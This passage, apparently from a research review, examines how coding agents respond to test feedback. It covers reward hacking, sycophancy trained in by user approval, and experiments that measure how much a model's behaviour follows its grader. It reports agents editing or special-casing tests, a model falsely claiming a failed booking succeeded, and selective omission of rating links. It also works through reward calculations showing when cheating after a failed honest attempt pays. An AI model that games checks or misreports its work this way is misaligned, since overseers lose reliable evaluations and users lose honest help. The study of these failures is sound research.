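LaMer's agents improved much more from one attempt to the next than agents with ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with LaMer and compared it with the same model trained on single attempts by the best of four standard methods. In Minesweeper, the LaMer agent cleared 44.1% of boards on the first attempt and 74.4% within three, while the ordinary agent went from 52.0% to 55.1%. In a simulated web shop, the LaMer agent went from 67.8% to 89.1%, and the ordinary agent from 73.4% to 75.2%. On two kinds of household task that neither agent had trained on, the LaMer agent reached 81.0% on one and 50.2% on the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinary agent.

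An agent can have a high success rate within three attempts without learning from the first two. If all the Minesweeper boards were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an agent that succeeded 44.1% of the time would clear 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than LaMer did. Real boards vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, but trying different things on each attempt could still account for much of the gain. Jiang and colleagues found that their agents' behavior was more varied than that of agents with ordinary training.

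ORBIT gives clearer evidence because Lin and colleagues report the success rate of each attempt separately. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games and tested it on two new ones. On the third attempt at a maze, their model succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary training and 22% with no training. In Mastermind, where the player has three guesses at a hidden three-digit code, the corresponding figures were 59%, 21% and 27%, so ordinary training made the model slightly worse than no training.

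The Mastermind result shows that the model learned to use its transcript, but not that it learned to use signs of success. There are only 120 possible codes, and after each guess the game reports how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. An agent that remembers these replies can rule out most codes even if it is never told that it lost. The maze transcript similarly shows which corridors the agent has already tried. After failing once, the ORBIT agent visited an average of 4.69 new squares in its second attempt, compared with 4.11 for the ordinarily trained agent and 1.64 for the untrained model, so most of the increase in exploration also appeared with ordinary training.

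Yang and colleagues report the highest scores, but they count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so a score cannot fall with more attempts. Within five attempts, their agent went from 66.4% to 100% in the web shop and from 40.6% to 77.3% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In noughts and crosses against a search program, it reached 67.2%, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for ordinary training. Comparisons between the methods depend heavily on the set-up. In this study LaMer reached 70.3% in the web shop, well below the 89.1% in LaMer's own paper.

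The most relevant ablation concerns LaMer's memory. Jiang and colleagues trained agents that kept only their reflections, only the records, or both.

| What the agent keeps | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Agents that kept only their own reflections did best in every game. In Sokoban, an agent that kept only the raw record solved fewer puzzles within three attempts than one with ordinary training, which solved 44.1%. Training therefore affected both how well agents interpret a failure and how they act afterwards. This fits LaMer's design, which rewards each reflection according to the result of the next attempt.

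Yang and colleagues varied the reward instead. With a LaMer-style reward for total success, their agent did nearly as well in ALFWorld, at 89.8% against 91.4%, but in the web shop it improved by less than one point over its attempts. None of the published ablations in either project or in ORBIT falsified the outcome of an attempt. ORBIT would suit such a test well, because an experimenter could remove only the line of congratulation from the transcript of a successful attempt and see whether the agent still repeated the winning route.

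### Feedback that agents disregard

Coding agents in 2026 still waste much of the feedback they get. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a program in stages, agents that had failed one stage never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. Their own tests often passed anyway, so they had little to alert them. When an agent's own tests passed, its code still failed the benchmark's tests in 28.7% of stages that came after a success and 75.5% of stages that came after a failure. When one of the agent's own tests failed, the agent usually dismissed it. That may sometimes be right, since the test can be wrong, but an agent that had learned to treat failures as strong evidence would investigate more often.

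An agent can also read a failure correctly and do nothing useful about it. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it could either update an outdated test or redesign its own change. It then ran the same test suite 22 times and another test 18 times, without editing anything, until it ran out of steps. In other cases, agents had better reasons to repeat a run, such as output that was cut off before the cause of the failure appeared.

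### Estimates of success inside the model

A policy's behaviour is only indirect evidence of whether it keeps an estimate of its success. Researchers can also look for such an estimate in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They usually train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts something, such as whether an attempt will succeed, from the activations alone.

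Probes can mislead when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at one task 90% of the time and at another 10% of the time, and a probe detects only which task the agent is doing. Given one successful and one failed attempt chosen at random across both tasks, the probe will rank the successful one higher 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, however, its ranking is no better than chance.

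*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem. It uses probes to read an agent's activations at four depths in a 40-layer model, after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. It tests each probe on tasks that were not used to train it, and compares successes with failures only within the same task. It also compares the probes with a simple predictor based on the length of the attempt, since long attempts may fail more often regardless of what the agent believes.

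Some findings suggest that models do carry such estimates. Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small set of units predicts how likely the current line of work is to end well. They call these *value neurons*, by analogy with the brain. A second set, the *dopamine neurons*, tracks changes in that prediction. If the reward comes only at the end and $V_t$ is the estimated chance of success after step $t$, the quantity in question is

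$$\delta_t=V_{t+1}-V_t$$

A passing test that raised the estimate from 0.40 to 0.73 would give a $\delta_t$ of 0.33. Xu and Yuksekgonul found value neurons across several datasets and models and report causal evidence that these neurons encode information related to reward. This evidence does not show that an agent's value neurons respond to test results, or that the agent uses those neurons when it decides whether to submit.

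In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, predicted its next move through a grid about half the time, compared with a quarter by chance. A probe also estimated the length of the model's route fairly closely, which in this task is a good indication of how near the agent is to its goal. But progress is different from expected success, and a model can represent the length of a planned route without representing the chance that the plan will work. The evidence is also correlational, and probes alone cannot show that the model uses this information.

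Researchers test for use by altering the activations and observing what changes, a technique called *steering*. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) steered models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, using seven directions associated with correct answers. The outputs changed, but no direction consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One direction had raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

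These were small tests, and the success rate may be the wrong thing to measure. If a model keeps an estimate of its success, raising that estimate should make it more confident without improving its answers. For an agent, a better measure is a change in effort, such as submitting sooner or running fewer tests.

Anthropic's research on its Claude models is closer to the situation of a coding agent. Its researchers identified activation patterns associated with emotions, including desperation. According to a figure caption reprinted by MarketNews, the desperation pattern rises as the model repeatedly fails a programming task and devises a way to cheat, then falls when the cheating program passes the tests. The fall suggests that the pattern may respond to test results, since the task was still unsolved. But this is one example, and the rise could reflect the length or difficulty of the attempt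 as much as the failed tests.

The same research also tested causation. According to The Decoder, a news site, Claude cheated more often when researchers strengthened the desperation pattern and less often when they strengthened a pattern for calm. In some runs with the desperation pattern strengthened, the model's written reasoning stayed methodical while it cheated, so the transcript alone would not have revealed the change. Anthropic suggests that training models not to associate failing tests with desperation could make them less likely to write code that cheats. The intervention shows that the pattern affects behaviour, but not that it is an estimate of success, since desperation could also follow from a shortage of time or pressure in the instructions.

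A more direct experiment, which does not appear to have been published, would change the last test report in a coding agent's history from a failure to a pass and leave everything else the same. Any difference in the activations would then come from the report, and measuring that difference before and after reinforcement learning would show what the training had added. A second step would set the activations back to their values for a failure while the agent reads the pass. If the agent relies on those activations to judge whether its program works, it should keep testing the program despite the passing report.

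## When agents serve the visible signal instead of the task

An agent that special-cases the public tests learns nothing from passing them, but it may still earn more reward than an honest agent. This depends on how often the grader checks anything else. Suppose that an honest attempt passes both the public and the private tests with probability 0.3, and otherwise passes neither. An attempt that special-cases the public tests passes them with probability 0.95, but passes the private tests with probability only 0.02. The grader uses the public tests alone on a share $s$ of the training tasks and the private tests on the rest. The average rewards are then

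$$\text{honest}=0.3,\qquad\text{special-casing}=0.95s+0.02(1-s)=0.02+0.93s$$

Special-casing earns more reward once $s$ exceeds $0.28/0.93\approx0.30$. In *RLEF*, every reward depended on private tests, so $s$ was zero. Barber and Denain found tasks where the agent can run the grader's own test suite, and in those tasks $s$ is effectively one.

A policy that can tell the two kinds of task apart earns even more. It special-cases where only the public tests count and works honestly elsewhere, for an average of $0.95s+0.3(1-s)=0.3+0.65s$, which is more than honest work alone earns at any $s$ above zero. The policy can misjudge some tasks and still come out ahead, since wrongly special-casing a privately graded task loses 0.28 on average, while special-casing a publicly graded one gains 0.65. If $s$ is 0.1, special-casing whenever some cue appears raises the average reward if the cue is more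 than about four times as common in publicly graded tasks as in the others. If $s$ is 0.02, the cue has to be more than about 21 times as common.

An agent that sees test results can use another strategy, which needs no cue. It makes an honest attempt, runs the public tests, and special-cases them only if they fail. A failed honest attempt would have earned nothing, so special-casing at that point can't lower the reward. If special-casing works as well after a failed attempt as it does from the start, this strategy earns $0.3+0.7\times0.95=0.965$ on publicly graded tasks and $0.3+0.7\times0.02=0.314$ on the others.

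| Share graded on public tests alone | Always honest | Always special-cases | Tells the tasks apart | Special-cases only after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.300 | 0.314 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.113 | 0.365 | 0.379 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.495 | 0.509 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.485 | 0.625 | 0.640 |

The last strategy scores highest in every row because the grader scores a dishonest failure no lower than an honest one. At $s=0.1$, switching to special-casing after a failure gains 0.113 on average, so switching would lower the score if penalties for extra turns or detection subtracted more than that on average.

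### Learning a known loophole

Training can strengthen an exploit that a policy rarely tries. In one small experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment with a deliberate flaw that let a solution replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but didn't mention that the model could replace it. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers.

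The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each problem, so at that rate about one group in 70 would contain such an answer. The formula of Golubev and colleagues strongly reinforces a rare success on a hard problem. If such an answer was the only one in its group to earn the reward, its advantage would be about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each of the others.

The model found the loophole within 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% were correct but also replaced the tests. The original model and one trained on the same problems without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

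This is strong evidence that the reward produced the behaviour, at least in a small model. The model wrote only one response to each problem and saw no test results, so the finding is not evidence that it was pursuing a visible signal.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when tests they can read conflict with their instructions. It uses 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. An AI model altered the tests to create two versions of each task, one in which a single test requires a wrong value and another in which two tests require different results from the same operation.

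The agents had instructions to follow the written specification, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate was also the cheating rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the competitive problems with one wrong value. The two collections aren't directly comparable, because the agents had a full set of tools for the bug-fixing tasks and none for the competitive problems.

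Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code to handle the tests as special cases, or changed how the program compared values so that a wrong answer counted as right. On the bug-fixing tasks with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used a wider range of methods.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the agents' access to the tests and the number of submissions on the bug-fixing tasks.

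| Set-up | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can read and edit the tests | Frequent | High |
| Agents can read the tests but not edit them | Lower for models that mainly edit tests, but other methods remain | About as high |
| Agents cannot see the tests | Near zero | Lower |
| One submission | 33% | 80% |
| Several submissions, with feedback on failures | 38% | 83% |

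The last two rows average over all the models, and the cheating rates in them come from the version with contradictory tests.

Hiding the tests removes both the temptation and the opportunity to cheat. An agent that can't see a wrong expected value is unlikely to produce it, so the near-zero rate doesn't show whether the agent would have cheated given the chance. Read-only tests are more informative because some agents still passed by special-casing them, so their cheating wasn't just careless editing of a file they had been told to leave alone.

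The increase from 33% to 38% is consistent with agents special-casing the tests after an honest attempt fails. It probably understates the effect of feedback, because an agent with only one submission could still use its tools to run the visible tests before submitting.

### When the agent can read the scoring function

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported a larger difference in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). It ran o3 on HCAST, which consists mostly of software tasks, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research. It found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run.

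METR suggests that the difference may arise because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and might also have put the idea of bypassing it into the model's context. But RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different software to connect the model to its tools in the two collections. Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence against difficulty as the cause, since their agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. However, RE-Bench tasks can be solved honestly, so difficulty could matter there in a way that it cannot on impossible tasks.

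METR also used different methods to detect hacking on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the groups of tasks where they had found cheating. On HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. In a trial on runs by an older Claude model, the AI monitor caught four of the five known hacks and the search for high scores caught three. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but the monitor would have to have missed nearly all the hacking on HCAST to account for a 43-fold difference.

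Running the same tasks with and without a visible scoring function would distinguish between these explanations. Without that comparison, the result supports a link between seeing the scoring function and exploiting it, but doesn't show how strong the effect is.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Benchmarks from 2026 cover more models and more kinds of task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings. In one, the model has three attempts at a programming problem with one wrong test, and after each attempt it reads the expected and actual output of every test. Five of the settings involve no programming. In one of these, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every frontier model in the study exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's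 Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

The same study compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models learned to exploit tests during training or learned a general style of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Before the training, some models were also too weak to complete the more complicated tasks, even by cheating.

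In the benchmarks discussed so far, agents often had no honest way to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differs in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

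Thaman counts six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers and skipping required steps. Only one of the six is overfitting to visible checks, so the overall exploit rate measures more than that behavior. Blocking the shortcuts lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without reducing honest success. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

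Longer projects give visible tests more room to mislead. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features in ways the written specification already requires. The benchmark measures

$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

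where each term is the share of tests passed. Agents including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large programs had small gaps.

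The most extreme case was a fake compiler that stored the correct output for each visible test program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program chose between the candidates by their visible scores, so it kept the fake one. The selection calculation applies here, with $s$ equal to one and a search program in place of the optimiser.

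Deliberate exploits were rare, however. In a more typical failure, an agent built a database that handled each kind of query correctly by itself but couldn't combine them. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but an agent trying to build a good database could have made the same mistake. Showing the agents tests that combined features cut the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but it widened the compiler's gap by 25 points and made little difference to several other programs.

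*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract a task's hidden tests. These results come from different tasks and can't be ranked against the percentages above, but they show that the behaviour persisted in models from later in 2026.

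Rogero also notes that the evidence on capability is mixed. Stronger models generally cheated more on *ImpossibleBench* but had smaller gaps on *SpecBench*. The benchmarks' designs may explain much of this difference. Extra skill can only help an agent cheat on *ImpossibleBench*, where the tasks can't be passed honestly, but on *SpecBench* it also produces better programs. In the selection calculation, if an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time instead of 30%, special-casing every time is the better strategy only when $s$ exceeds 0.62. Greater skill can therefore reduce the incentive to cheat while also making more exploits possible.

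### Training on users' reactions

A user's reaction can be visible feedback, part of the reward, or both. The agent can read an angry reply and respond to it. It may never see a thumbs-down given after the conversation, but the developer can still use that rating in training. In either case, the agent can please the user without helping them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling.

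In another setting, users asked for emotional support, and some rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the other users appropriate advice. It could recognise these users from background information about their character. The conversation contained only one reply from the model, so the model had to predict the user's approval without ever reading it. Like the policy that tells two kinds of task apart, the model had a clear enough cue to earn reward from the harmful behaviour, even though very few users rewarded it.

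Standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often failed to detect the change. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some cases, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and learned to discourage users from booking instead. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reactions were unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce when users react this way, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

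OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

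The weight given to users' clicks works like the share $s$ in the selection calculation. If a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on clicks, training favours flattery once clicks make up more than $0.2/0.7\approx29\%$ of the total weight. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much the clicks contributed. Small trials before release also looked good, partly because they measured the same kind of approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

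By 2026, the company behind the Cursor code editor was training its coding model, Composer, directly on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that can produce a new version about every five hours. In a trial against the previous version, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often.

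Two flaws in how the company turned reactions into rewards also emerged during training. At first, the developers discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model began to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Later, it asked more and more clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward.

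The invalid requests that Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate could have a simpler cause. Negative rewards make the model's ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all its actions must add up to one, actions that aren't penalized become more likely. Invalid requests could therefore become more common during training without the model predicting anyone's reaction.

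An agent can also influence which users' reactions reach the developer. In a customer-service setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model is instructed to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers count it as gaming if the model omits the link more often for an angry customer than for a friendly one. Omitting the link doesn't help the angry customer, so it is harder than flattery to explain as a clumsy attempt to help.

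### Misreading, habit and the goal of passing

None of these results directly establishes that an agent's goal is to pass tests. The agent may have misunderstood the instructions, or it may be repeating a habit that earned reward in training. The US standards agency NIST defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. This definition is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, but a high cheating rate can then include misunderstandings.

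Some of this behaviour comes from models misreading what the user wants. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on the competitive problems with contradictory tests, including one that made the impossible request to follow the specification and pass all the tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest guidance, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty tests. The rate for o3 fell from over 85% to 33%. Many of the models had apparently treated passing the tests as part of the request, although GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time even under a prompt that didn't ask them to pass the tests.

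Clearer instructions reduced cheating much less on the bug-fixing tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell only from 66% to 54%. METR had a similar result with o3 on one RE-Bench task, using 20 runs for each prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
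| The work will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between the rows could be due to chance, but none of the instructions came close to eliminating the behaviour. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans for cheating respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. o3 could therefore recognise the conflict when asked, though it may not have considered it while making the plan.

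Habit is harder to rule out. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so cheating there must come from something the model already learned or from how it interprets the task. In some runs, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like behaviour left over from training. A habit could explain it even if the model had no plan suited to the task.

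In a second example, the experiment with the known loophole, attempts to replace the tests became more common even when researchers removed every successful hack from the training updates. Correct answers that also replaced the tests, though they didn't need to, stayed in the updates and still earned reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the tests along with writing correct code, much as Turner's account of reward would predict. The model also learned to hack when other versions of the prompt explained more about how the tests should work, so confusion about the function's purpose is not the main explanation.

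A fixed habit doesn't explain everything either. Agents in *ImpossibleBench* used different methods depending on the test. According to Rogero, agents trained by Alibaba's Qwen team looked for other commands after the team blocked the ones the agents had been using to cheat. This flexibility suggests the agents were choosing actions for their results. Those results might still have been a means to something else, such as completing what the agent took to be the user's request.

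The agents' written reasoning is of limited help in explaining their behaviour, because a model may produce a reason that fits what it did without that reason having caused it. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the episodes with exploits, which often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though training had not used any written reasoning.

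The strict prompt from Zhong and colleagues comes closest to the earlier proposal of giving an agent false feedback that it has reason to doubt. An agent driven by the signal should then keep trying for a pass. GPT-5 almost never did this on the competitive problems but did on about half of the bug-fixing tasks. When the researchers let it flag a bug-fixing task for a person and stop, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. GPT-5's pursuit of a pass therefore depended heavily on its other options, which would be odd if passing were its dominant goal.

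An agent that cheated under every prompt might still not value the visible result itself. An approval-driven agent would also cheat if it expected the visible tests to decide its score. Only changing the agent's beliefs about the grader would show which motive it has.

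## When agents reason about a grader they cannot see

A coding agent can have beliefs about its grader before it runs any tests, and some of these beliefs come from pretraining. A language model's training text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, advice on passing hidden tests and descriptions of how AI companies score their models, so the model starts agent training with some idea of what a grader is. In an online discussion of research on reward-seeking, one reader suggests that training might strengthen this idea by reinforcing concepts such as "test" and "success criterion" whenever they help the model produce higher-scoring work. Researchers could test this hypothesis by altering the relevant activations.

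Other beliefs come from regularities across training tasks, which the policy learns through the optimiser's updates. If graders in thousands of tasks reject programs that print extra text, the policy will learn not to print any. This could be just a habit. The policy has a model of its grader only if it can combine what it has learned with new information, for example by changing what it does when it finds out that a particular grader ignores extra text.

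The prompt and the workspace can also contain clues about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from late in the training of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In another example, a model added irrelevant text processing to its program because a grading file in its workspace checked for it. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

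Reasoning about a grader differs from reacting to feedback. Let $g$ stand for a possible grader, $h$ for the history the agent has read, $a$ for its next action, and $G$ for the grader's verdict, which is 1 for approval. The agent's estimate of its chance of approval is

$$P(G=1\mid h,a)=\sum_g P(g\mid h)\,P(G=1\mid g,h,a)$$

A failed test mainly changes the second factor, the chance that the work satisfies a given grader, while a clue about how the grading works changes the first. Suppose an agent thinks its program has a 0.9 chance of passing the hidden tests and a 0.2 chance of facing a grader that rejects programs without comments. Its program has none, so its chance of approval is $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. Adding comments raises this to 0.9 without changing any test result, so an agent that wanted only to pass the tests would have no reason to add them.

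### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research wanted to measure reward-seeking, which they define as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The grader can be one used in training or testing, or a system that monitors the model after release. The definition also covers models that please the grader only as a means to another goal.

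The simplest experiment would be to tell the model in the prompt what the grader prefers, but a capable model may disbelieve the claim, or recognise the situation as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. The team therefore used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as true. The model then gets an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention the claim.

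The claims concerned three choices of programming style that don't affect whether a program is correct. The first was whether to build a list with a *comprehension*, a compact Python expression, or with a for-loop, which takes several lines. The second was whether to use single or double quotation marks, and the third was whether a program should handle errors gracefully or stop at once.

For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the team described a world in which a claim was true, and a language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents. The documents covered only what the grader or someone else preferred. They never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because a model trained on such examples might simply have copied the behaviour.

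In early experiments, each model learned about only one party's preference, and the results were impossible to interpret. The team trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

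The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If $R$ is the share of programs that use a feature $f$, $G$ here is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party and $\neg f$ is the alternative style, then

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

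The invented figures below show how the gap would come out for four models.

| How the model responds | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when the preferences are reversed | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Follows users | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Writes more comprehensions because the documents keep mentioning them | 65% | 65% | 0 |

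For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate $R$ to *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. An eight-point gap between 46% and 54% is 0.32 in log-odds, while one between 90% and 98% is 1.69.

### Tests on models with known tendencies

To check the measure, the team trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the gaps for every copy favoured the party it was trained to please. For the copy trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions.

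On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing copy's average gap slightly favoured the grader. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and training had moved the copy towards users on every set. The measure therefore detected the direction of the change, but the sign of the gap alone was not enough to identify what the team had trained the copy to do.

Another check used two models that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the unit test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and their unmodified counterparts the same documents. The figures below are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over conflicts between the grader and either users, leadership or European law.

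| Model | Grader gap before reward-hacking training | Grader gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had independently reported that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, another open model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a habit of editing tests would not by itself explain why the models adopted the grader's preferred style. The training seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

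The comparison does not show that cheating caused the increase, because some or all of the increase might come from training against a grader of any kind. A fairer control would be the same model after equally long reinforcement learning on tasks it could not cheat on.

The cheating models also seem to have learned to look for information about grading. When the team asked the gpt-oss-120b version, in an ordinary chat, which style users preferred, 23 of its 96 answers gave no usable preference. In those answers, it tried to consult a nonexistent source, such as a code repository. This could be a habit from training, since there was no grader to find and no tool to search with.

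### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four saved checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They compared every pair among the four parties, on all three style choices and in both directions, which took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Each model wrote code in 14 kinds of task, including the team's four original coding tests and ten that placed a small programming job inside a moral or safety dilemma.

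The average gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the opposing party was users, leadership or European law. The estimated probability of a real increase was at least 0.9995 in each case. Gaps between parties other than the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little, which is evidence against a general increase in obedience to whatever the documents described.

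The trend was clear on short Python tasks, but on ordinary agentic programming exercises the estimated probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81. These exercises are among the tasks in the study most similar to a coding agent's bug-fixing work. The team doesn't know whether the models were less inclined to please the grader on these exercises or just less likely to recall the documents.

The main result is also harder to interpret because the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims more often in its written reasoning. In the ten added tasks, even among the longest fifth of reasoning traces, about 1% of the early checkpoint's traces mentioned them, compared with 11% of the late checkpoint's. The average gap still grew when the team repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's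 answers on any added task, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual sample.

On the four original tests, the models' reasoning hardly ever mentioned what users, leadership or European law preferred. A conflict between the grader's preference and the users' can rule out a wish to serve users as the motive only if the model has the users' preference in mind. A model that remembered only the grader's preference might take it as a sign of good style and follow it for everyone's benefit. Every checkpoint could usually state both preferences when asked directly, but the model may not have used that knowledge while programming. The gap could therefore have grown partly because the grader came to mind more easily.

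### When honesty depends on the grader

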